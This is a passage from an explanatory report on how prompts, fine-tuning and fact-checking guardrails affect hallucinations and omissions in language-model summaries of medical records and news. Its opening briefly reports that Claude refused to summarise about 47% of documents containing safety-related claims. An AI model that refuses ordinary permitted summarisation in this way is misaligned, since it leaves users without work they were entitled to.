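These documents were extreme cases, with claims such as health misinformation presented as the findings of large studies. Many of Claude's failures were also easy to notice, because it refused to summarise about 47% of the documents with safety-related claims. On historical, political and other subjects where the models had no firm view, every model reported at least 86.6% of claims faithfully with the direct prompt. Most lines in a patient's record are probably more like those claims. But patients do describe symptoms that don't fit their diagnosis, and a summariser that corrects these descriptions would remove information the next doctor needs. Reasoning first is therefore not a safe default for summaries, even though it helps with many other tasks.

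### Repeating passages and listing names

Repeating a passage in the prompt gives the model a second copy to draw on, which could make the passage less likely to be lost in the summary. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) compared this method with longer instructions. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters summarised the abstracts of eight papers on yeast. The baseline prompt was the single word "Summarise". Two other prompts added instructions, one for a concise abstract and the other for a concise abstract with named sections. The remaining four kept the baseline wording but repeated one or two sentences from the source. A program selected either key sentences or random ones.

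The study scored each of its 336 summaries with six measures of similarity to the original abstract, including ROUGE and BERTScore. The average score was 0.545 for the baseline, 0.505 for the request for a concise abstract, and 0.576 when the prompt also named the sections. Repeating two key sentences raised it to 0.632, but repeating two random ones raised it further, to 0.680. If repetition worked by drawing attention to important content, repeating the key sentences should have raised the score more. Repeating a random sentence also made summaries more similar to the key sentence than repeating the key sentence did.

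These scores measure similarity to the abstract and don't count hallucinations. A summary that copied the whole abstract would score close to 1, so repetition may have raised the scores simply by leading the models to copy more. A prompt for a concise abstract should lower similarity even if every statement in the result is correct. Jaaouine and King call their work a pilot study and note that no person checked the summaries. Their results are a reason to test repetition on real records, but don't show that it makes summaries more accurate.

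Entity-guided prompting aims at a narrower type of error. A separate program first finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the source, and the prompt then lists them for the summary to cover. This should make the model more likely to use the listed names than invented ones. Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *NewsLensAI*, tried it on 1,500 news articles and reported about 60% fewer hallucinated entities. With Llama 3, the overlap between the entities in the summary and those in the article rose from 93.1% to 98.7%, and BERTScore rose from 0.80 to 0.88.

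All these measurements were automatic, and the two-page paper doesn't give the counts behind the 60%. The method is also limited because a summary can contain only the right names and still connect them wrongly, like the note that gave an uncle's medical history to the father. For medical records, the list would need to include at least medicines, doses and diagnoses, and the study didn't test that.

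Developers can also add information from outside the source. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the main type of failure in all three models. Giving the models related facts from a database of medical research raised their average faithfulness score on an entailment classifier by only 0.013, which was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Extra facts could do harm in a summary of one person's record, because a true statement that isn't in the record still counts as a hallucination.

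### Demanding accuracy

The most obvious instruction is not to make mistakes. Peters and Chin-Yee tested this and two other prompts in their study of overgeneralisation, which covered ten models and 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. The plain prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, wording that had improved results on other tasks in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

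The accuracy prompt made overgeneralisation more common. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with the plain prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Odds are the share of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the share without one, so the rise from 65% to 80% with ChatGPT-4o slightly more than doubled the odds. The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall.

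Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. For 100 medical abstracts, the table gives the percentage of summaries that introduced a generalisation not in the source.

| Model | Plain prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

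The accuracy prompt more than doubled DeepSeek's error rate but nearly halved Claude's. The systematic prompt improved only LLaMA's summaries. A prompt that a hospital chose by testing one of these models could therefore make another model's summaries worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have an effect like "ironic rebound" in people, who find it harder to avoid a thought when they try to suppress it. They present this as an untested idea and caution against treating models like people. Alternatively, the instruction may have been too vague, since an overgeneralisation such as "parental warmth is protective" doesn't look like an inaccuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, which targets the error directly, but they didn't test this.

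Temperature had a larger effect than wording. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. This result comes from 400 of the summaries, all by models that the researchers used through a programming interface, because the chat websites don't offer the setting. A temperature of 0 doesn't prevent all errors, since all the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found occurred at that setting. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people and by five models, and found that people's were clearly more faithful whether the models' temperature was 0, 0.3 or 0.7.

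The study tested only one wording of the accuracy prompt, and all ten models date from March 2025 or earlier. It also counted only overgeneralisations, so its results don't show whether the prompt reduced fabrications or contradictions.

### Revising a prompt in several rounds

Institutions usually develop prompts by trial and error. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) recorded the results of each step, using transcripts of simulated ward rounds, in which a whole team discusses a patient. Two doctors divided one case into separate facts and checked whether each model's note reported them correctly. They then rewrote the prompt three times to address the errors they found.

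The first version of the prompt was a detailed template. The second gave the model the role of a documentation assistant and told it to review the transcript thoroughly. The third added a required section for orders and medicines, because the models kept leaving out parts of the plan. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of correct facts rose from 57% to 61% and then to 74%, while omissions fell from 32% to 17%. The team tailored the fourth version to the Claude family, but Claude's share of correct facts fell to 69%. These figures come from a single case, so the drop and part of the earlier gain may be noise.

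Another model, by contrast, got 66% of the facts right with the first version but only 43% with the second, which was meant to make notes more complete. Its note shrank from 751 words to 383. With the third version, it got only 50% right.

The detailed template's headings could prevent omissions, but they could also lead to fabrications when a topic had not come up. The template had subsections for most organ systems, and models sometimes wrote plans for systems that nobody had discussed. In one note, a model wrote that no blood transfusion was needed, although the team had never mentioned transfusion. Another note included a plan for staff to clarify the patient's wishes about resuscitation, which had not come up either.

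The researchers then tested the fourth version of the prompt on five cases, including the one they had used to develop it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% of the facts right, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 80% with the same prompt. Changing the model therefore improved accuracy about as much as three rounds of rewriting the prompt had on the original case. Omissions fell from 21.6% to 9.3%. Unsupported statements rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, though this increase was not statistically significant. The newer model's notes were also twice as long, at 1,094 words on average, and Verma and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was better at the task or left out less because it wrote more. The doctors who judged the notes knew which model had written them, and their initial agreement was only moderate.

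### Which instructions help, and why results don't transfer

The instructions with the best support name something specific that the note should contain. Asgari and colleagues used rules on negative findings, doses and quantities, and Verma and colleagues used a section for orders. Omissions fell in both studies. Worked examples can help with an error that is hard to describe in a rule. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes adding a few examples to the prompt because GPT-4o kept attributing past events to the current visit. Such examples should be free of hallucinations, since the model may imitate those too.

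There is much weaker evidence that general demands for care or accuracy reduce errors. The accuracy prompt backfired in most models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and Asgari and colleagues got better notes after removing the "life or death" warning, although they changed other things at the same time. One plausible reason is that "include all negative findings" makes particular words more likely, whereas "be accurate" doesn't favor any particular words.

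Prompts seem better at reducing omissions than hallucinations, and the evidence that they reduce hallucinations is weaker. In both clinical studies, hallucinations were already rare under the first prompts and did not clearly decline with later ones. Entity lists greatly reduced invented names, but this was shown only in news summaries and only by automatic measures.

Detailed instructions appear to help newer models a little. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared a one-sentence instruction with a prompt that gave guidance for each subject area, using five models and five collections of texts. Human-written summaries won 74% of the comparisons on faithfulness against models given the short instruction, and still won 68% against models given the detailed prompt.

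These gains may not carry over to another institution, for several reasons. Models respond differently to the same prompt, as DeepSeek and Claude did to the accuracy prompt. Researchers often develop a prompt on the same few documents they use to score it, so some of the improvement may be specific to those documents. A new instruction can also change the length of the summary, which shifts the balance between omissions and unsupported statements. A prompt that reduces one type of error can also increase another that the researchers didn't count.

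An institution therefore has to test a prompt on its own documents, count omissions and hallucinations separately, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The institution may not control when that happens. In Verma and colleagues' study, the supplier of one of the two best first-round models discontinued it before the second round.

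## When does fine-tuning make summaries more faithful, and when less?

An institution that holds a model's weights can keep the same model for years, regardless of the supplier's updates, and can fine-tune it on documents like its own. Fine-tuning can make summaries more or less faithful, depending largely on the training examples, and summaries written by competent doctors are not always good examples.

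### How a model learns from reference summaries

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects sources with a reference summary for each and trains the model to reproduce the references. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

*x* is the source with its instructions, *y*ₜ is token *t* of the reference summary, and the sum runs over all the summary's tokens. The logarithm is natural. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigns it probability 1, and adds more the lower its probability is.

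Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most of the studies below use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. The weights are stored in matrices, or large tables of numbers. If a matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and perhaps 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A hospital with a few graphics processors can therefore fine-tune a large model.

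The SFT loss doesn't measure whether the source supports a token. Suppose the doctor in the invented telephone consultation writes "She takes paracetamol 500 mg" because she remembers the dose from an earlier appointment, although the record doesn't give it. If the model assigns "500" a probability of 2%, that token adds 3.9 to the loss, and training can reduce this to 0.7 by raising the probability to 50%. But nothing in the source shows which patients take 500 mg. The model can only learn that a dose usually follows the name of a medicine and that 500 is a common one, so it will also write "500 mg" for a patient who takes twice as much.

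*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes this problem, saying that standard training makes models "blindly imitate the training data". It proposes a negative reward for names in the reference summaries that a classifier judges to be non-factual. Standard training can teach omissions in the same way. If doctors usually leave a certain kind of fact out of their summaries, a model trained on those summaries is penalized for including it.

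### Reference summaries with facts from elsewhere

Unsupported facts are common in training datasets. XL-Sum pairs BBC news articles with the short summaries that their writers produced for the same web page. When people reviewed a sample of the English summaries for the XL-Sum paper, they found that 37% contained information that a reader could not infer from the article. A journalist may give a person's full name or an explanation only in the summary.

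*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) compared these references with the output of seven summarisers on 6,370 articles. The summarisers included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a simple program that copies two sentences from the article. GPT-3.5 also served as the judge, splitting each summary into facts and checking them against the article. It accepted 85% to 90% of the facts in the machine summaries but only 69% of those in the references.

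The judge wrongly rejected many facts. It accepted only 88% of those from the copying program, whose sentences come straight from the article, and it rejected 6% to 14% of facts when checking them against the summary they came from. The true figures are therefore probably higher for every summariser. But a gap of at least 16 points is too large for these errors to explain, especially since the judge made fewer mistakes on the references than on any of the machine summaries in the second test.

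Journalists write such summaries to get people to read the article, so writing them this way isn't bad journalism. Gilhuly and Shahzad ask whether references of this kind are "impossible examples that effectively encourage hallucination" when a developer trains a model on them, but they didn't train a model to test this.

### A test with cleaned examples

Hegselmann and colleagues give the clearest answer, because they trained the same model on the same patients' summaries with and without the unsupported facts. Two final-year medical students found 286 hallucinations in 100 doctor-written summaries. Of these, 52 were conditions the notes did not support, and only 15 contradicted the notes. The team then removed or replaced every marked passage to produce a cleaned version of the 100 summaries.

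They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, on each set. They also tested GPT-4 with five example summaries from one set or the other in its prompt, and with no examples. Each of the five versions summarised the notes of 20 new patients, and the annotators marked the summaries without knowing which version had produced them. The figures are averages per summary.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Words |
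|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, trained on 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original summaries in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned summaries in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the fine-tuning examples cut Llama's hallucinations by 40%. The summaries stayed about as long and missed about as many key facts as before, so the model did not become more faithful by writing less. Cleaned examples should stop a model from learning to add unsupported facts, but there is no reason they should make it better at reading the notes. The error counts fit this explanation, since unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries while contradictions went from 3 to 4.

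With only 20 patients, the size of the effect is uncertain. The number of hallucinations varied so much between summaries that, if the two sets of 20 are treated as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. Comparing the summaries patient by patient might give a firmer result. The annotators also disagreed often. Only 59% of the hallucinations in the generated summaries had been marked by both annotators before discussion.

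Hegselmann and colleagues did not test Llama without fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped it. They did test GPT-4 without examples, and it had about as few hallucinations as with cleaned examples. The five original summaries may have made GPT-4 slightly worse, although Hegselmann and colleagues call the difference between original and cleaned examples marginal. An institution that already has a strong model might therefore gain little from showing it doctors' summaries. GPT-4 without examples had less than a third as many hallucinations as the better version of Llama, a much larger difference than cleaning the summaries made.

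The same study shows how word-matching scores can hide the problem. The team trained an older model, LED, on tens of thousands of uncleaned summaries, and it had the highest ROUGE score of all the models. But when the annotators rated the summaries' consistency with the notes, LED scored no better than the doctors' own summaries and below both Llama and GPT-4. It had learned to write like the doctors, including their habit of adding facts, and ROUGE measures how closely a summary's wording matches theirs.

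Cleaning training summaries by hand is slow, although 100 examples are few for machine learning. Hegselmann and colleagues cite an earlier medical study that revised 45,000 training summaries automatically and also reduced hallucinations. But automatic cleaning requires a way to detect hallucinations, and the detector Hegselmann's team built from GPT-4 found only about a fifth of those their annotators had marked.

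### Ordinary fine-tuning on hospital reports

Most institutions would probably fine-tune on the records they have, without cleaning them. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, did this at the Charité hospital in Berlin with reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. Each report had a detailed findings section and a short impression that summarized it. The team trained seven small open models, with one to nine billion parameters, to write the impression from the findings, using 1,900 reports for training and 100 for testing. A radiologist in training then checked summaries from the four models with the best automatic scores, consulting a senior colleague where the summary and the original differed.

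Each of the four models hallucinated in 23% to 25% of its summaries. Of the 114 hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body for the reopened vessel and 31% named a wrong vessel. Either mistake could mislead the next doctor. The models' ROUGE and BERTScore results were close together and did not reflect how often such errors occurred.

Omissions were even more common. In 53 of the 100 reports, the findings included something else that mattered, such as a complication. The models mentioned it in only 25% to 38% of those cases, and the best model got it completely right in 10 of the 53. In one example, the patient had a bleed during the procedure that stopped by itself. All the models' summaries left out the bleed and stated that there had been no complication.

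The training examples may be partly responsible, since Eminovic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original impressions were incomplete. If most impressions end with a phrase like "no complications", and some omit a complication recorded in the findings, a model can reduce its loss by writing the phrase every time. The prompt also gave very specific instructions about a score for how well blood flow had returned, but little guidance on the rest. The models were small, and the team stored their weights at reduced precision to save memory, which can reduce accuracy.

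The study did not test any model without fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the error rate. It does show that nearly 2,000 examples from a large stroke centre were not enough to make models of this size safe to use unchecked. Eminovic and colleagues want a radiologist to approve every summary.

### Training against marked errors

Another approach is to keep flawed summaries in the training set, rather than remove them, and train the model to avoid their errors. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four open models with one to eight billion parameters summarise news articles and chat conversations, then had GPT-4o mark every phrase that the source did not support. Of the 111,897 summaries, 43% contained a marked phrase. Because models wrote the summaries, the errors were of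 the kind that models make.

The baseline was ordinary SFT on the unmarked summaries. Against it, Huang and colleagues tested three ways to use the marked phrases as well:

- Gradient ascent reverses the SFT loss for marked tokens, so that training lowers their probability *p* by adding the term log *p*.
- Unlikelihood training adds the term −log(1 − *p*) for each marked token, which is also smallest when *p* is 0.
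- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's.

Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training look similar but behave differently once a token has become unlikely. The unlikelihood term is 0.69 when the token's probability *p* is 50% and 0.01 when *p* is 1%, so reducing *p* further barely lowers the loss. Gradient ascent minimizes log *p*, which falls without limit as *p* approaches 0, so training can keep lowering the loss by suppressing the same few tokens, even if this damages the rest of the model. That is probably why gradient ascent helped only when the errors had a weight of 1% in the loss. With larger weights, it could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped at a weight of 70%.

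On the conversations, the largest model's summaries scored 4.58 out of 5 for consistency after ordinary SFT. Gradient ascent raised this rating to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. AlignScore, a separate automatic measure of support, rose from 0.900 to 0.918, 0.918 and 0.928, respectively. With the smallest model, unlikelihood training worked best, and task vector negation slightly lowered the consistency rating.

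These gains are modest, and no person checked them. GPT-4o both marked the errors used for training and rated the summaries for consistency, so a model could score higher by avoiding whatever GPT-4o tends to flag, including false alarms. AlignScore makes this less of a worry because it comes from a different program. An example in the paper shows the kind of errors that can remain. A woman who has to shop, cook and clean has no time to collect some balloons, and a friend offers to do it if she texts him the shop's address. In the summary from a model trained with task vector negation, she asks for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, and has already given him the address.

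### Training on pairs of summaries

Preference tuning uses two summaries of the same source, one better than the other. It doesn't need anybody to mark the exact words that are wrong. The most common method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

−log σ(β [*r*(*g*) − *r*(*b*)]), with *r*(*y*) = log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the source, *g* the good summary and *b* the bad one. The model in training gives a summary *y* the probability *p*(*y* | *x*), and a frozen copy from before training gives it *p*₀(*y* | *x*). The log-ratio *r*(*y*) is positive if training has made *y* more likely and negative if less likely. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the constant β, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy.

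Take a pair in which *g* says that the patient stopped propranolol in 2023 and *b* says that she takes it now. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Suppose that after some training *r*(*g*) is +2 and *r*(*b*) is −3, which means that the good summary has become about 7 times as likely and the bad one about 20 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss is

−log σ(0.1 × [2 − (−3)]) = −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47.

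The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the good summary would also have become less likely. What the model learns from DPO therefore depends on how *g* and *b* differ. If the good summaries in the training set are also shorter, or written in another style, the model can reduce the loss by learning the length or the style.

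Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, tried to control this difference by making the bad summaries out of the good ones. The researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, wanted a small model for settings where rules forbid sending data to an outside service. They used reference summaries of news articles as the good examples. To make the bad ones, they used a program to replace names, places and similar details with false values, then had a language model paraphrase one or more sentences and add unsupported information. They trained Qwen2.5 models with LoRA and used GPT-4o to judge what share of the statements in each new summary the article supported.

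| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helped the two smallest models most and was no better than SFT for the larger ones. Even the gain for the smallest model is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper lists its score before tuning as 0.74 and the standard deviation of its DPO score as 0.04. Model size mattered more than tuning. The 3-billion-parameter model before any tuning (0.91) was more faithful than the 1.5-billion-parameter model after DPO (0.86), and the next larger model before tuning was more faithful than the 3-billion-parameter model after DPO. On these figures, an institution whose computers can run the next larger model would do better to use it than to fine-tune the smaller one.

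The kind of error in the bad summaries also made a difference. The smallest model scored 0.71 when trained on pairs that differed only in names and similar details, no better than the untuned model. It scored 0.77 when the bad summaries also had a small amount of invented material, but only 0.71 when they had a lot. Lakara and colleagues think that very bad summaries let the model learn the good summary's style instead of its faithfulness. These differences are small and come from a single very small model. The team also tried three bad summaries for each good one, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, but this worked no better than using one.

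The method also treats the reference summary as free from errors. That would often be false for the BBC's summaries, and doctors' summaries have the same problem. If *g* contains a dose that the doctor added from memory, DPO makes the model more likely to output that dose, just as SFT does.

### Training on a score

A developer can also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need reference summaries as targets. The model writes its own summaries, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from any automatic measure, but the model learns only what that measure can detect.

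Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, trained Flan-T5-Large, a 2022 model with fewer than a billion parameters, on meeting transcripts. The reward was their Entity Hallucination Index, which rises when a summary uses the right entities (names of people, organisations, places and the like) and falls when it includes unsupported ones, leaves out important ones or dwells on too few. Index scores moved erratically between 0 and about 0.55 before training and mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6 afterwards. The overlap between entities in the summary and those in a human-written reference summary also improved, from mostly below 0.5 to frequently between 0.6 and 1.0.

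In the paper's example, the model's summary before fine-tuning described a new deal between IBM and Oracle, although nobody in the meeting had mentioned IBM. After fine-tuning, the summary described an existing agreement with Oracle and Microsoft. The improvement looks real but is hard to measure, because Katwe and colleagues report ranges without averages and nobody counted hallucinations by hand. The scale of their scores is also unclear. If each component lies between 0 and 1, the printed formula can only give scores from about 0.20 to 0.64, yet the paper reports scores of 0 and 0.12.

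In *CHI*, the same three researchers (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) add separate scores for relations and quantities, which this reward leaves out. One of their examples is a financial summary that reports growth of 18% when the source gives 12%. Its entity score was 0.92 because every name was correct. In a medical example, a faithful summary that said "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" scored 0.27, while one that invented conditions scored 0.30. Matching terms through a medical catalogue gave the faithful summary the higher score. By their count, entities accounted for only 28% of the errors in medical summaries, and wrong relations for 52%. A wrong relation connects the right names in the wrong way, so training on the entity score does not discourage it.

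They also compared the entity and relation scores with human ratings of 16 summarisers. The entity score's rank correlation with the ratings for factual consistency was only 0.15, and the relation score's was 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no association. With only 16 summarisers these numbers are rough, but they don't suggest that a higher entity score reliably means a more faithful summary.

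Noisy references can cause problems even here. In the entity score defined by Katwe and colleagues, an entity that is missing from the source counts in the summary's favour if it also appears in the reference. They call this "beneficial abstraction", and in a news summary it may be beneficial. In a summary of a patient's record, however, the score would reward the model for guessing the name of a clinic or drug that the doctor had added to the reference from memory.

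Fine-tuning can also reward a summary for usefulness, measured by how well a program can predict some outcome from it, such as whether the patient will need another appointment. *MaxIM* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that this reward alone leaves room for hallucination. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, whereas a summary of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 1,660 bits. Once the summary contains the few facts that predict the answer, many different texts earn the same reward. Such training usually also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so the model tends to fill the rest of the summary with fluent, plausible sentences, whether or not the source supports them.

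### When shorter or copied summaries look more faithful

Measures of faithfulness have the opposite weakness. Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to score lower on faithfulness, and that very short ones could score highly while leaving out too much. They therefore chose their best models by the average of faithfulness and completeness. DPO raised this average from 0.62 to 0.65 for the smallest model and from 0.80 to 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose gain came almost entirely from more complete summaries.

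Copying has a similar effect. A sentence taken word for word from the source is always supported, so a detector will nearly always pass it. When Katwe and colleagues ran MiniCheck, a widely used detector, on the 16 summarisers, seven received a perfect score, and many of the summaries consisted largely of copied sentences. In another of their examples, MiniCheck gave a perfect score to a summary of a bank's results that left out 1.5 billion dollars set aside for bad loans. Their own entity-trained model also sometimes copied names exactly at the expense of good paraphrase.

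Copying isn't necessarily bad in a sensitive record, where a doctor may prefer the patient's own words to a paraphrase. But comparing two models is misleading if one has learned to interpret the source more accurately and the other has only learned to copy the safest sentences. We can't tell from Huang and colleagues' results which of these their models learned, because they measured faithfulness without counting missing facts. A third automatic measure, BARTScore, fell for most of their models. They describe BARTScore as the probability of reconstructing the source from the summary, and suspect that their training methods make the measure unsuitable. If that description is right, a lower score could also mean that the summaries contained less of the source.

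Hegselmann and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by counting words and missing key facts as well as hallucinations. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can do the same on a few dozen records. It should include the untuned model in the comparison, since neither their study nor the one in Berlin shows whether the hospital would be better off without fine-tuning.

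## What can guardrails on the output catch or repair?

All the prompts and fine-tuned models described so far left some errors in their summaries. Output guardrails check the finished summary for these errors. They don't need access to the model's weights, so an institution can add them to a commercial model as well as to its own. Companies also call content-safety filters "guardrails", but these filters look for violence, sexual content or self-harm. They don't check facts, and they can damage the summary of an abuse statement or a psychiatric note.

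### Checking a summary claim by claim

A typical checker splits the summary into claims, finds the source passages relevant to each claim, and tests whether they support it. The system then flags, deletes or rewrites the unsupported claims, or withholds the whole summary.

Suppose a summary of the invented telephone consultation contains the sentence "She takes propranolol and has no fever." The checker splits it into two claims, because a single verdict would hide that only one of them is correct. For the first claim it finds line 3, which records that the patient stopped propranolol in 2023, so the judge should reject the claim. For the second it finds line 2, which supports it.

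A judge can read all of a short transcript, but a hospital file may run to hundreds of notes, so the checker has to search it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for such files built from open models. Llama 3.1 70B splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, a search program retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes, matching both words and meanings, and a second program ranks them by relevance. Llama then compares the summary's statement with those retrieved and assigns one of three labels. "Supported" means the notes fully back the statement, "Not Supported" means they contradict it or back only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means they don't mention it. The checker also gives a reason for each label.

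In their worked example, the program accepted 27 of the 30 claims in a summary of one hospital stay. One claim it rejected was that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they did it for a procedure. A reader could easily miss this invented cause, because the patient really was intubated.

Each step can go wrong. One summary said that several tests, including a heart ultrasound, showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. Llama turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which makes no medical sense. Splitting a summary into claims also doesn't always make the judge more accurate. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o's average accuracy was about four points lower on lists of claims than on whole summaries, although the prompts also differed.

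The search can miss the passage that supports a claim, which makes a correct statement look invented. Chung and colleagues' checker became more accurate as it retrieved more statements, and was still improving at 50, the most their hardware allowed. The search can also find only an outdated passage. If a note from 2022 lists propranolol and the search misses a later note saying it was stopped, the checker will accept "She takes propranolol." Even if the search finds both notes, the judge still has to take their dates into account. Chung and colleagues found that listing the statements by date worked no better than listing them by relevance, and suspect that the judge was insensitive to time. Their checker also treats everything in the notes as true, so a mistake that a doctor has since corrected can still support a false claim.

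### How well a checker agrees with doctors

To test the program, Chung and colleagues took the records of 100 patients from MIMIC. They used the doctors' own summary of each hospital stay and had Llama write a second one from the notes. Three clinicians judged each of the 13,290 statements from these summaries. The majority verdict became the standard, and cases where all three disagreed were reviewed further. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. At that pace, a doctor would need over an hour to check a summary with 30 claims, which is the main argument for having a program do the checking.

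On Llama's summaries, the program's verdicts matched the consensus standard for 88.8% of short claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Two clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. Chung and colleagues conclude that the program may check facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the program because it was scored against a consensus, while each clinician was scored against another individual, who also makes mistakes. If two clinicians each departed from the consensus on 6% of claims, independently of each other, they would agree on only about 88%. By this rough calculation, a typical clinician would match the consensus on about 94% of the claims and 92% of the sentences, which would make the program worse than a clinician on claims and about as good on sentences.

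These averages also depend mostly on easy cases, because the notes supported most of what Llama wrote. The clinicians often disagreed about which statements were wrong. Among claims from Llama's summaries that at least one of them labelled "Not Supported", agreement was only 34%, about what it would be if one clinician had disagreed with the other two on nearly every claim. So a guardrail's flags will often be debatable even when the detector works as intended.

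The program also had trouble distinguishing inventions from contradictions. When it labelled whole sentences from Llama's summaries, it never used "Not Addressed", the label for statements the notes don't mention, and tended to use "Not Supported" instead. This does no harm if the system treats the two labels alike, but it matters for repair, because only a contradiction can be corrected from the notes.

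Agreement was lower on the doctors' own summaries, at about 79% even with the two negative labels combined. These doctors, like those in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, had added facts that were not in the notes. Chung and colleagues warn that the same could happen when a doctor edits a machine-written draft. A guardrail that runs after the edit may flag the doctor's true additions along with the model's fabrications.

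The same version of Llama wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, so it may have missed some of its own errors. The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. Everything ran on a single machine with four graphics processors, so a hospital could use this design without sending records to another company.

### Why most flags are false alarms

False alarms are an even bigger problem when a detector checks single sentences than when it checks whole summaries, because a smaller share of sentences contain errors. In an illustrative example, 15 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, which is close to the 1.47% error rate that Asgari and colleagues found. The detector catches 80% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

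It catches 12 of the 15 and misses 3. It also flags 10% of the 985 good sentences, which is about 98 false alarms. Of roughly 110 flags, 12 are right, or about one in nine. In general, if *r* is the share of sentences that are unsupported, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of good sentences that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

*s r* / (*s r* + *f* (1 − *r*)).

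This imaginary detector has a balanced accuracy of 85%, higher than any detector's average in the tests by Tamber and colleagues. Yet it would raise about three flags in a note of 29 sentences, the average length in the study by Asgari and colleagues. A doctor would have to check the flags in about three notes to find one real error, and might soon stop reading the flags.

If the detector gives scores, as HHEM does, the system flags every sentence that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but adds false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the same 1,000 sentences, again with illustrative rates.

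| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 60%, wrongly flags 2%) | 9 | 6 | 20 | 31% |
| Middle (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 12 | 3 | 98 | 11% |
| High (catches 95%, wrongly flags 30%) | 14 | 1 | 296 | 5% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm an error could do and how long a flag takes to check. A high threshold makes sense for allergies, because a missed error can be very dangerous and a reader can check the allergy line in seconds. A low threshold would do for the date a headache began. A system could set a different threshold for each kind of claim.

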